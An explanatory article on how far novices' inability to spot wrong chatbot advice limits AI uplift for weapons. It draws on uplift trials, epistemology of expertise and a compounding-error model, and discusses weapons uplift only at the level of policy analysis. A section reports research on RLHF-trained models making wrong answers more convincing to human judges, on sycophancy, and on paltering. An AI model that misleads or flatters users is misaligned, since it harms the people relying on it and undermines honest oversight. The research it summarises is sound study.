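# Novices' inability to detect wrong AI advice as a limit on weapons uplift

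## What is the claim that wrong AI advice limits what novices can do?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Since at least 2023, AI developers and security researchers have asked how much those answers would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They call this help *uplift*, meaning what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do without it, usually with the internet alone.

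One argument for expecting little uplift is that the people who need a model's help with hard science are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. An unreliable model would then lead its least skilled users into failures that a trained scientist would avoid, and most of the benefit would go to people who were already capable.

Developers care about the least skilled users because few people have both the motive for mass killing and the ability to carry it out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how AI could narrow the gap between skill and motive, and quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". OpenAI took a similar view in 2023. Its safety tests of GPT-4 indicated that the model's output would be most useful to people without formal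 scientific training, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to estimate how much AI could increase the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. The yearly chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex pathogen by ten percentage points and also enabled them to plan an attack. That increase is equivalent to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The estimate assumes that AI would make these graduates able to produce the pathogen, and wrong advice from a chatbot is one reason to doubt that.

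A *novice* here is a person without training or practice in the task at hand, though studies draw the line in different places. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) limited participation to people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, but half of them came from biological fields. An *expert* is someone trained and practised in the task itself, which is a stricter test than a degree in a neighbouring subject. For example, the leading civilian virologists who staffed a new Soviet weapons facility in the 1970s needed about five years to learn the work, even with experienced weapons scientists to teach them. This account comes from Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, whose guest is a biodefence scholar at George Mason University and has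 interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models give some *wrong advice*, meaning output that would make the task fail if someone followed it.
2. The task has steps at which one error is enough to make the whole attempt fail (a *critical failure*).
3. Novices notice and correct a smaller share of the wrong advice than experts do. That share is the *detection rate*.
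4. So the same model raises an expert's chance of success more than a novice's.

The models of 2023 to 2025 made mistakes. The best-known kind is the *hallucination*, a plausible statement that is false or has no basis. In the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in summer 2025, models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for help choosing materials for one task. How often current models err is a separate question. The size of the effect depends on the answer, because a model that made no errors would leave novices with nothing to detect.

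The claim about fatal steps is more open to dispute. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak write that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. Where they are right, a user who makes a mistake loses some time and tries again. Practice may correct poor technique, but a user who has accepted a false instruction will repeat the same error on every attempt. The argument therefore applies only to errors that the user cannot recover from or never suspects.

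The claim therefore depends mostly on detection. Hong and colleagues observe that experts can judge a model's output critically and ask it well-aimed questions, whereas novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. They offer this as one possible reason why models that score well on biology tests gave little help in the laboratory, but their trial did not measure detection directly. Research in a different field supports the idea. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who used chatbots on machine-learning problems, cites earlier work in which beginner programmers struggled both to prompt models and to verify the output. Poor prompting can make an attempt fail even when the model answers correctly, because the novice may have asked the wrong question, and checking the answer for accuracy would not reveal that.

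### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox and its forerunners

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* states the argument most clearly. She is responding to people who think chatbots can supply *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that is hard to write down and mostly acquired by practice or from a teacher. In the podcast interview, she gives an example from laser physics. Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory the trick, which was how to grease the thread that held the crystal. The British group still needed about a year to match the results.

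Optimists about AI reply that a model can give step-by-step instructions and then help the user troubleshoot. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that users without enough knowledge of the field "will be unable to evaluate the accuracy of AI‑generated guidance and solutions". The paradox is that the help is most useful to the people who can least safely rely on it. She adds that recent experiments have found critical errors, which a non-expert would not spot, in AI-written protocols and troubleshooting advice. She thinks experts are better able to interpret such output but would also have to test it in the lab.

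The observation is older than her article. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) noted that hallucinations might frustrate or mislead malicious actors, but predicted that these errors would probably disappear as developers improved their systems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley went further in the interview, saying that a user who cannot evaluate a chatbot's output may go down a path that consumes all their resources, and that this is in a way good news for non-proliferation. The Bulletin's 2024 article is also sceptical. It points out that models get things wrong, that scientists must still check computational results by experiment, and that skill in handling living material is a greater barrier than getting hold of it. It does not argue that novices in particular miss the errors, so it supports premise 1 but not premise 3.

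Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From his case and from past efforts to document work on viruses, they identify elements of success that language models can put into words. They address tacit knowledge in general and do not rebut the claim that novices can't detect wrong advice. Their main example still counts against that claim, because an amateur who succeeds at difficult chemistry must have found some way to tell good instructions from bad.

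### Invented, subtly wrong and unsafe advice

"Wrong advice" covers some errors that are much easier to catch than others. Some output is simply invented. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a nuclear weapons specialist who asked ChatGPT about his own career and received a convincing account with made-up quotations and sources, including testimony to Congress that he had never given. He noticed at once because the account was about him. A stranger would have found it persuasive, but invented references can at least be checked, and a patient reader could have searched for the testimony and failed to find it.

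Subtly mistaken advice is much harder to detect. It may be nearly right, or right for a different laboratory. A Soviet case shows that even correct instructions can fail at a new site. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent a plant in Kazakhstan some 400 pages of documentation and a sample. The plant's staff tried for two years without success. The designers then came in person, but production still took three more years of adjustment to local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The documentation may have been entirely accurate. A model can mislead a novice in the same way by repeating a sound published procedure, and checking the source would only confirm that the procedure is genuine.

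*Unsafe advice* is output that would injure the person who follows it, or others nearby. It overlaps only in part with wrong advice, since a procedure can be dangerous to its user and still work. Its security consequences also differ. A would-be attacker who hurts himself may be out of action, but an accident with an infectious agent can also harm other people. There is little evidence on AI and unsafe laboratory advice. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) comes closest, but it discusses AI-enabled biological research in general. It argues that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability while the capabilities for such research are expanding.

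### Refusals, materials and hands-on skill

A novice using a chatbot can fail even without believing a false answer. The model may refuse to help, the novice may be unable to obtain materials or equipment, or the novice may understand correct instructions but lack the manual skill to carry them out. Different changes affect each of these limits. Better models reduce the effect of wrong advice but don't affect controls on materials, while removing a model's safeguards makes it answer more questions but not more accurately.

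The trial by Hong and colleagues separates some of these explanations. The developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, and participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory to choose from, so filters and procurement cannot explain much of what went wrong. A lack of hands-on skill can, but the trial does not cleanly distinguish failures of skill from failures of judgement. Participants still had to choose the right material from the inventory, and bad advice could mislead them there.

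Libya bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a black-market network. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts that they were later found still in their delivery crates because nobody in Libya knew how to use them.

Skill and judgement are easier to confuse because writers call both tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues distinguish them by how long each takes to learn. They estimate that manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing failures that no document covers takes years. Catching a model's errors depends on the abilities that take longer to learn, which appears to support the argument. But they conclude that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and that expert judgement may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. If so, a novice's poor detection rate matters less than it seems,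 because the errors that only an expert would catch would mostly concern steps the attacker can avoid. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute this. She holds that even error-free instructions would be hard for a novice to use, because they don't give the novice laboratory skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions. Her objection is about skill, so unlike the paradox about detection, it would still apply if the model were perfectly accurate.

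### A weak form and a strong form

The argument supports a weak conclusion and a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that a novice gains less from a model that makes errors than from one that is always right. This follows almost directly from the premises, and the novice could still gain a lot. The strong conclusion, which step 4 asserts, is that experts gain more than novices from the same model.

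The strong form follows from the three premises only if experts have at least as much to gain from the correct part of a model's advice as novices do. Experts may gain less, because they already know much of what the model can offer and have to spend time checking the rest. When the spy Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American atomic bomb to Moscow, Soviet physicists adopted the design in the hope of saving time. On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, they then had to redo the calculations and laboratory work they had meant to skip. They could verify the design, but doing so took up the time they had hoped to save. OpenAI also judged in 2023 that GPT-4's information would be most useful to people without scientific training, which points against the strong form.

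Whether novices or experts gain more from a model can also depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 1% to 5%, and an expert's from 40% to 55%. The expert gains more in percentage points (15 versus 4), but the novice gains more in relative terms, since the novice's chance is multiplied by 5 and the expert's by about 1.4.

The most direct challenge so far to the strong form of the claim comes from written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models often raised novices to expert level or above, and that novices who deferred more to the model did better. It also reports that a plausible but misleading answer often hindered novices more than an outright refusal did, as one would expect if novices have trouble telling good output from bad. Both findings make sense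 if the models were usually right, because deference would then help on average but set the user back badly when an answer was false.

Different parts of the argument need different evidence. Error rates for newer models show whether there is still much wrong advice to catch (premise 1). Records of where laboratory attempts broke down, and whether people recovered, show at how many steps a mistake ends the attempt (premise 2). Experiments in which people of varying skill judge a mixture of good and bad output test whether experts catch more errors than novices (premise 3). Studies of tools that check answers for the user also help test this premise. A trial with only novices, like that of Hong and colleagues, measures how much novices gain when all these factors are combined, but it cannot show whether the strong form of the claim is true because it has no experts for comparison. Testing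 the strong form requires a study that gives novices and experts the same model and the same task, and compares each group with similar people who have only the internet.

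## Why is it hard for a non-expert to recognise wrong advice?

People had trouble telling good advisers from bad ones long before chatbots existed. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman put the problem in its modern form in *Experts* (2001). He asked whether a novice who cannot become an expert in time can have good reasons to believe one apparent expert over another when the two disagree.

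Goldman defines a novice as someone who either has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them enough to use them. A scientist can judge a colleague's claims more easily because she can compare them with what she already believes about the field. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot check whether it is true and *exoteric* if the novice can. Many of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice also struggles to judge whether they would support the conclusion if they were true. Someone who knows a little and trusts that knowledge too much falls outside Goldman's definition, but could easily do worse than a novice.

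### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, applied to chatbots

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can still use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past track records. He had human advisers in mind, and some of this evidence helps much less when the adviser is a chatbot.

A novice who cannot follow an argument may still learn something from how an expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and a rival answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman is wary of relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to almost everything, so a novice can learn very little from its manner. The novice could ask a second model to criticise the first, but would then have to judge between them.

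Agreement between advisers helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that an instruction is correct, and let X and Y stand for two models each endorsing it. The novice should revise their odds that H is true by this factor:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The first ratio is the evidence from X alone, and the second is the evidence Y adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a novice who hears from them has still heard only one opinion, however many followers there are.

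Suppose a model endorses 80% of correct instructions and 20% of wrong ones. A novice who initially thinks an instruction is as likely to be right as wrong should be 80% confident in it after the model endorses it. Endorsement by a second, independent model of the same quality would raise that to 94%, but a second model that shares all the first one's mistakes would leave it at 80%. Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in that text may appear in all of them. For two real chatbots, the figure probably lies between 80% and 94%, and the novice has no good way to tell where.

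Credentials help non-experts judge human advisers, but they are only partly useful for judging AI models. A model's test scores are rather like exam results, but a professional qualification often reflects supervised practice, while most of these tests consist of written questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with high scores did not help much in the laboratory. A score also describes average performance, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong.

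Signs of bias are often among the easier things for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot usually has no financial stake in a particular answer. Its developer wants satisfied users, which may affect how it answers, but this pressure applies to all its answers and gives the novice no reason to doubt one more than another.

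Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today can become one that novices can check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see whether a mechanic's repairs work.

Users can judge a chatbot by its track record too, but that record is mostly on other questions. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people form beliefs about language models in much the same way as they do about each other. We assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar will also write good sentences. Similarly, a user who has seen a chatbot handle textbook chemistry well may trust it on an obscure procedure where it is much weaker. The user has no track record for the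 new question until they act on the answer. If the result appears within an hour and costs little, a novice can test the advice and move on. Track records help much less when a result takes weeks or uses up scarce materials.

### Advice as a credence good

Economists have studied a similar problem that buyers face. A shopper can judge a jacket before buying it, and a bottle of wine after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced a third category, the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

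*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of this research, explains that the customer can see only whether the problem has gone away. If it has, the customer still does not know whether a cheaper treatment would have worked. The review cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. One explanation is that doctors recognise unnecessary operations and refuse them, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in health or habits.

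Advice on a long technical procedure is partly a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after use. When an attempt fails, a novice may not know whether the advice, the materials or their own technique caused the failure. Even when a step seems to work, they may not be able to tell whether the result is good enough for later steps.

Warranties and legal liability, the usual protections against cheating by experts, are of little use here because they rely on customers who can complain openly. Someone planning an attack can't sue the developer, and would risk exposure by showing the work to a specialist. These protections also address dishonesty, but a chatbot's mistakes mostly resemble bad diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave bad diagnosis out of their model, which covers sellers who know what the customer needs and may lie about it.

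### Fluent prose and even confidence

A person who is out of their depth often shows it by hesitating or misusing a technical term, but a language model's wrong answers can be as polished as its right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell the two apart.

The researchers recruited 301 adults in the United States, most of whom had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not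 show this to participants.

They then compared how well the models' confidence and the participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence, based on their internal probabilities, scored 0.75 to 0.78, while participants who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.6. Very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the participants.

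Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions across a wide range of model confidence, which lowered the two models' accuracy to 55% and 50%. Participants accustomed to better performance had no reason to expect this. The selection is a weaker explanation for their low score at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that score does not depend on how much people trust the model overall.

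A second experiment varied the length and wording of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra text did not help them judge the answers, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Wording was more useful because people lowered their confidence when it expressed doubt. They judged the answers better when the researchers selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

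The study had no group of trained experts. It compared participants by how much they thought they knew about each topic, and those who rated themselves higher were not clearly better at judging the answers, but self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for training. The results show that lay people are bad at spotting a model's errors, but not that experts catch more of them.

### Training that rewards approval

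Steyvers and colleagues suggest that one cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If the raters miss subtle errors, this process can reward wrong answers that look right.

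Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python, to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. Judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own test cases.

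Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task (47% to 70% with a different reward model) and from 30% to 48% on the programming task. The judges worked at least as hard on the trained models' output, so carelessness does not explain the change. Because the judges had limited time, we can conclude less about someone with weeks to check, and the study did not vary the judges' skill.

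Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training method in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judging, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

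The judges' results still show that a model can make its errors much harder to spot without becoming more accurate. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary chatbot training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more unverified claims, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). The study counted misleading language but did not test whether readers recognised it.

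A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or sycophantic. Sycophancy is a particular problem for someone trying to work out why an attempt failed. Suppose a novice has a theory about the cause and asks the model whether it is right. If the model would agree with a bad theory as readily as with a good one, its agreement is no evidence that the theory is right. Models can be sycophantic to experts too, but this misleads experts less often because they propose fewer bad theories.

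### Noticing, locating and repairing

To recover from an error, a user has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault and find what would work instead. A novice can often tell that something is wrong without being able to locate the fault or fix it.

If a driver replaces a part on a chatbot's advice and the car still won't start, anyone would notice the failure. Finding the cause requires knowing how the parts work together, because the diagnosis may have been wrong, the new part may be defective, or the driver may have fitted it badly. Fixing the fault requires knowledge of the alternatives, which the driver lacked when they first asked the chatbot.

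In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had some sense of where the model was weak but did not improve on its answers. After judging the model's answer, they gave their own, which matched the model's in 82% of cases. Where they disagreed, the model was right on only 39% of questions, compared with about half overall. Their replacement answers were right 33% of the time, which was better than the 20% or so expected from picking at random among the other three options, but worse than keeping the model's answers.

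When the model's wording matched its real confidence, participants got better at judging which of its answers were wrong. But they still did not know the right ones, so their own answers were no more accurate.

There is less evidence on locating errors, because Wen and colleagues asked their judges only whether each output was correct. Their examples suggest why locating an error can be hard. Before training, the model tended to write programs in clearly separated parts, and in one case the judges could easily trace the mistake to a single part. After training, it wrote more tangled programs, and judges who could not follow the logic ran a few simple tests instead. In the same example, the program written after training passed every test the judges wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the program written before training.

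The detection rate in the argument about weapons counts only errors that a user both notices and corrects. A study that measures noticing alone will overstate this rate. If a novice notices 60% of errors, locates half of those and corrects half of the ones they locate, their detection rate is 15%.

A user who suspects an answer is wrong can benefit even without finding the error, by stopping before they waste more time and materials or by starting again from a better source. Where attempts are cheap and quick, trial and error can also make up for a lack of understanding. But a would-be attacker who notices a problem and gives up has still failed.

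### Can novices rely on indirect cues?

Novices can look for warning signs that don't require knowledge of the field. They can check whether a reference exists, ask the same question several times, or see whether an explanation contradicts itself. They can do this routinely for every answer, even when they don't suspect an error.

A novice can detect some errors because the advice contradicts itself. Before training, Wen and colleagues' reading model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which judges easily caught. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. A novice who relied on contradictions to spot errors would have caught fewer of them after training, even though the model was no more accurate.

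Asking a model the same question several times has a similar weakness. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, so disagreement among them is a good reason to doubt them. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time. Goldman's point about followers applies here too, since several answers from one model are not independent opinions. When the answers differ, the novice learns only that at least one is wrong and may not know which.

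Repeated questions and reference checks are therefore better at catching invented facts and unstable guesses than at catching a sound procedure that does not suit the user's laboratory. The model can adapt such a procedure only if the user describes how their equipment or materials differ, and a novice may not know which details to mention.

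## How much do unnoticed errors lower the chance of success?

A chatbot that is right four times in five can be very useful for a single question but nearly useless for a long procedure in which every step must be right, because one uncorrected mistake makes the whole procedure fail. A short formula shows how large this effect can be and how much it depends on the user's ability to catch mistakes.

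Suppose a task has n steps that must all be right. At each step the user gets advice from an AI model, and the advice is wrong with probability e. The user notices and corrects wrong advice with probability d, the detection rate. A step fails only when the advice is wrong and the user misses it, which has probability e(1 − d). If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

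[1 − e(1 − d)]^n

Engineers have made calculations of this kind for decades. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces them to American work on the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. Alan Swain's method, presented in 1962, assigns each human action a probability of error, and allows for recovery from mistakes and for errors that make other errors more likely. In economics, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product, as a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, output rises steeply with workers' skill.

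### A task with twenty steps

The values here are illustrative, not estimates. The task has 20 steps. The novice catches and corrects 10% of wrong advice, and the expert 80%. Without a model, the novice has a 70% chance of getting each step right, and the expert has a 90% chance.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Novice's chance of success | Expert's chance of success | Novice's gain over no model | Expert's gain over no model |
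|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.08% | 12% | – | – |
| 20% | 1.9% | 44% | 1.8 points (24-fold) | 32 points (3.6-fold) |
| 5% | 40% | 82% | 40 points (500-fold) | 70 points (6.7-fold) |
| 1% | 83% | 96% | 83 points (1,050-fold) | 84 points (7.9-fold) |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9 points (1,250-fold) | 88 points (8.2-fold) |

When a fifth of the advice is wrong, the novice gets through each step 82% of the time and the expert 96%. This difference compounds, so after 20 steps the expert is 23 times as likely to have succeeded.

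Small improvements in the AI model also compound. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% multiplies the novice's chance of success by about 21. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an economic model of work as a sequence of steps, where productivity rises nonlinearly with AI quality.

A novice can make up for poor detection with a better model. The novice misses 90% of errors and the expert 20%, so the novice needs a model that is wrong 4.5 times less often to do as well as the expert. A novice whose model is wrong on 4.4% of steps has the same 44% chance of success as an expert whose model is wrong on 20%.

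### Who gains more?

At a 20% error rate, the novice's chance of success rises 24-fold, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, while the expert's rises 3.6-fold, a gain of 32 points. As the model improves, the difference between their gains grows from about 30 points at a 20% error rate to about 40 at 10%, then shrinks. The gains are almost equal at a 1% error rate, and below about 0.95% the novice gains more. With a perfect model, both always succeed, and the novice gains more only because the novice started with a lower chance.

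In this example, the strong form of the argument, that experts gain more than novices, is therefore true in percentage points at most error rates but false for very reliable models. Measured as a ratio, the novice's gain is larger at any error rate below about 30%. If more than a third of the advice is wrong, the novice would do better without the model, while the expert can still benefit until half the advice is wrong.

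Percentage points are the better guide to risk because multiplying them by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. Even at a 20% error rate, novices would account for more of the extra successes than experts if at least 18 novices made an attempt for every expert who did.

When the starting chance of success is close to zero, a small change in assumptions can change the ratio a lot. If the unaided novice got each step right with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, the 24-fold gain at a 20% error rate would shrink to 1.6-fold. The absolute gain would also fall, from 1.8 to 0.7 percentage points, but both figures are small.

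The expert's gain also depends heavily on the starting point. Boring gives typical error rates for skilled actions of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, far lower than the 1 in 10 in the example. An expert who erred on 1 step in 100 would succeed 82% of the time without a model, so a model could add at most 18 percentage points. Boring's figures come from human reliability analysis, which mostly deals with established operations such as running a nuclear plant, so they may be too optimistic for a scientist attempting something new. Good data are scarce even in that field, and Swain told Boring he was disappointed by how little hard evidence researchers had gathered on human error rates.

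### Longer tasks and uneven errors

The number of fatal steps matters as much as the error rate. With five steps instead of 20, and a fifth of the advice wrong, the advice raises the novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points and the expert's by 22. With 200 steps and only 1% of the advice wrong, the novice succeeds 16% of the time and the expert 67%, although almost nobody in either group would succeed unaided. A model can therefore be reliable enough to put novices level with experts on a short task but still leave them far behind on a long one.

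n includes only the steps where an uncorrected error ends the attempt. If Jia and colleagues are right that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error, a procedure with 20 written steps may have an n of only five.

*Who Should We Fear More*, which models the steps leading to a biological attack, also finds that the number of steps changes who is likely to succeed. It assumes that a few actors are very capable and far more are weak. When many steps are necessary, the likely perpetrator is still a highly capable actor. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit, so a chatbot that gave excellent advice only on the easy steps would change little.

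The formula also assumes that every step has the same error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption for a model working alone, then tests it by asking models to keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. A novice who leaves errors uncorrected in a long conversation could therefore get worse advice later.

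Research has not settled whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the data reasonably well. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted new evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same data could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others.

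That possibility matters because novices could then succeed much more often at the same average error rate. A model that made no errors on half of all tasks and got 40% of the steps wrong on the other half would still have an average error rate of 20%. But the novice would succeed 50% of the time instead of 1.9%, and the expert 59% instead of 44%. The expert would lose most of their advantage because expertise isn't needed on the easy tasks and often isn't enough on the hard ones.

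Real AI agents' failures cluster on particular tasks to some extent. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An average error rate across many subjects may therefore be a poor guide to the chance of success on one task.

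### Trying again

People who fail can try again, but how much this helps depends on when they find out that something went wrong. If the novice sees only the final result, a 20% error rate means it takes about 53 full runs on average to succeed once, compared with just over two for the expert. More than a third of novices would still have failed after 53 runs.

If each step immediately shows whether it worked, the novice can repeat a failed step without losing earlier progress. The whole task then takes the novice about 24 single-step attempts, compared with more than 1,000 steps in 53 full runs, and takes the expert about 21. Step-by-step feedback nearly removes the expert's advantage, even though the novice is no better at spotting wrong advice before using it.

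*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the same effect with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief guessing blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, the thief needs about 500.

Feedback can help a great deal even if it does not come at every step. Simon also describes two watchmakers who each build watches of about 1,000 parts. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unfinished unit. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long as the second. In the 20-step example, a reliable check after every ten steps cuts the novice's work from more than 1,000 steps to about 146, and a check after every five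 steps cuts it to 54.

Good feedback also reduces how much the novice needs the AI model. Without the model, a novice would need about 29 single-step attempts, only four or five more than with it. In fields with fast feedback, such as software, wrong advice does less damage, but novices can also achieve more without advice through persistent trial and error. The comparison understates the model's benefit a little, since it assumes that an unaided novice always has something sensible to try next.

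The formula gives no credit for noticing an error without fixing it, although that can save a novice from finishing a doomed run.

### When retries do not help

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the last, which isn't true if the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong advice is the same every time the novice asks, and the novice never works out which step is at fault. At a 20% error rate, the novice then has only a 15% chance of ever finishing, however many attempts they make, compared with 67% for the expert. Step-by-step feedback would help, because the novice could see which step keeps failing and have good reason to distrust the advice about it.

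Models repeat errors more often on some tasks than on others. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led by three votes. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake, whereas a system that errs on 1% of steps typically fails after about 100. In a trial of 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, but one move in the full attempt took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had also given the model the correct strategy, and they note that the method works only if the right answer is the most common one.

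AI agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt to a mistake than to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback.

Materials, money and the risk of discovery can also limit retries. If they allow only three full runs, the novice in the example has a 5.6% chance of at least one success and the expert 83%. Time limits retries as well. The novice needs an average of 53 runs to succeed, which is manageable if each takes an hour but hopeless if each takes a month.

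Results can also be ambiguous, so a test may miss some failures. If a test after each step never rejects good work but misses one failure in ten, the novice finishes with everything right 65% of the time. If it misses half, the figure is 12%. That is still much better than 1.9% with no test, but the novice may wrongly believe that every step worked.

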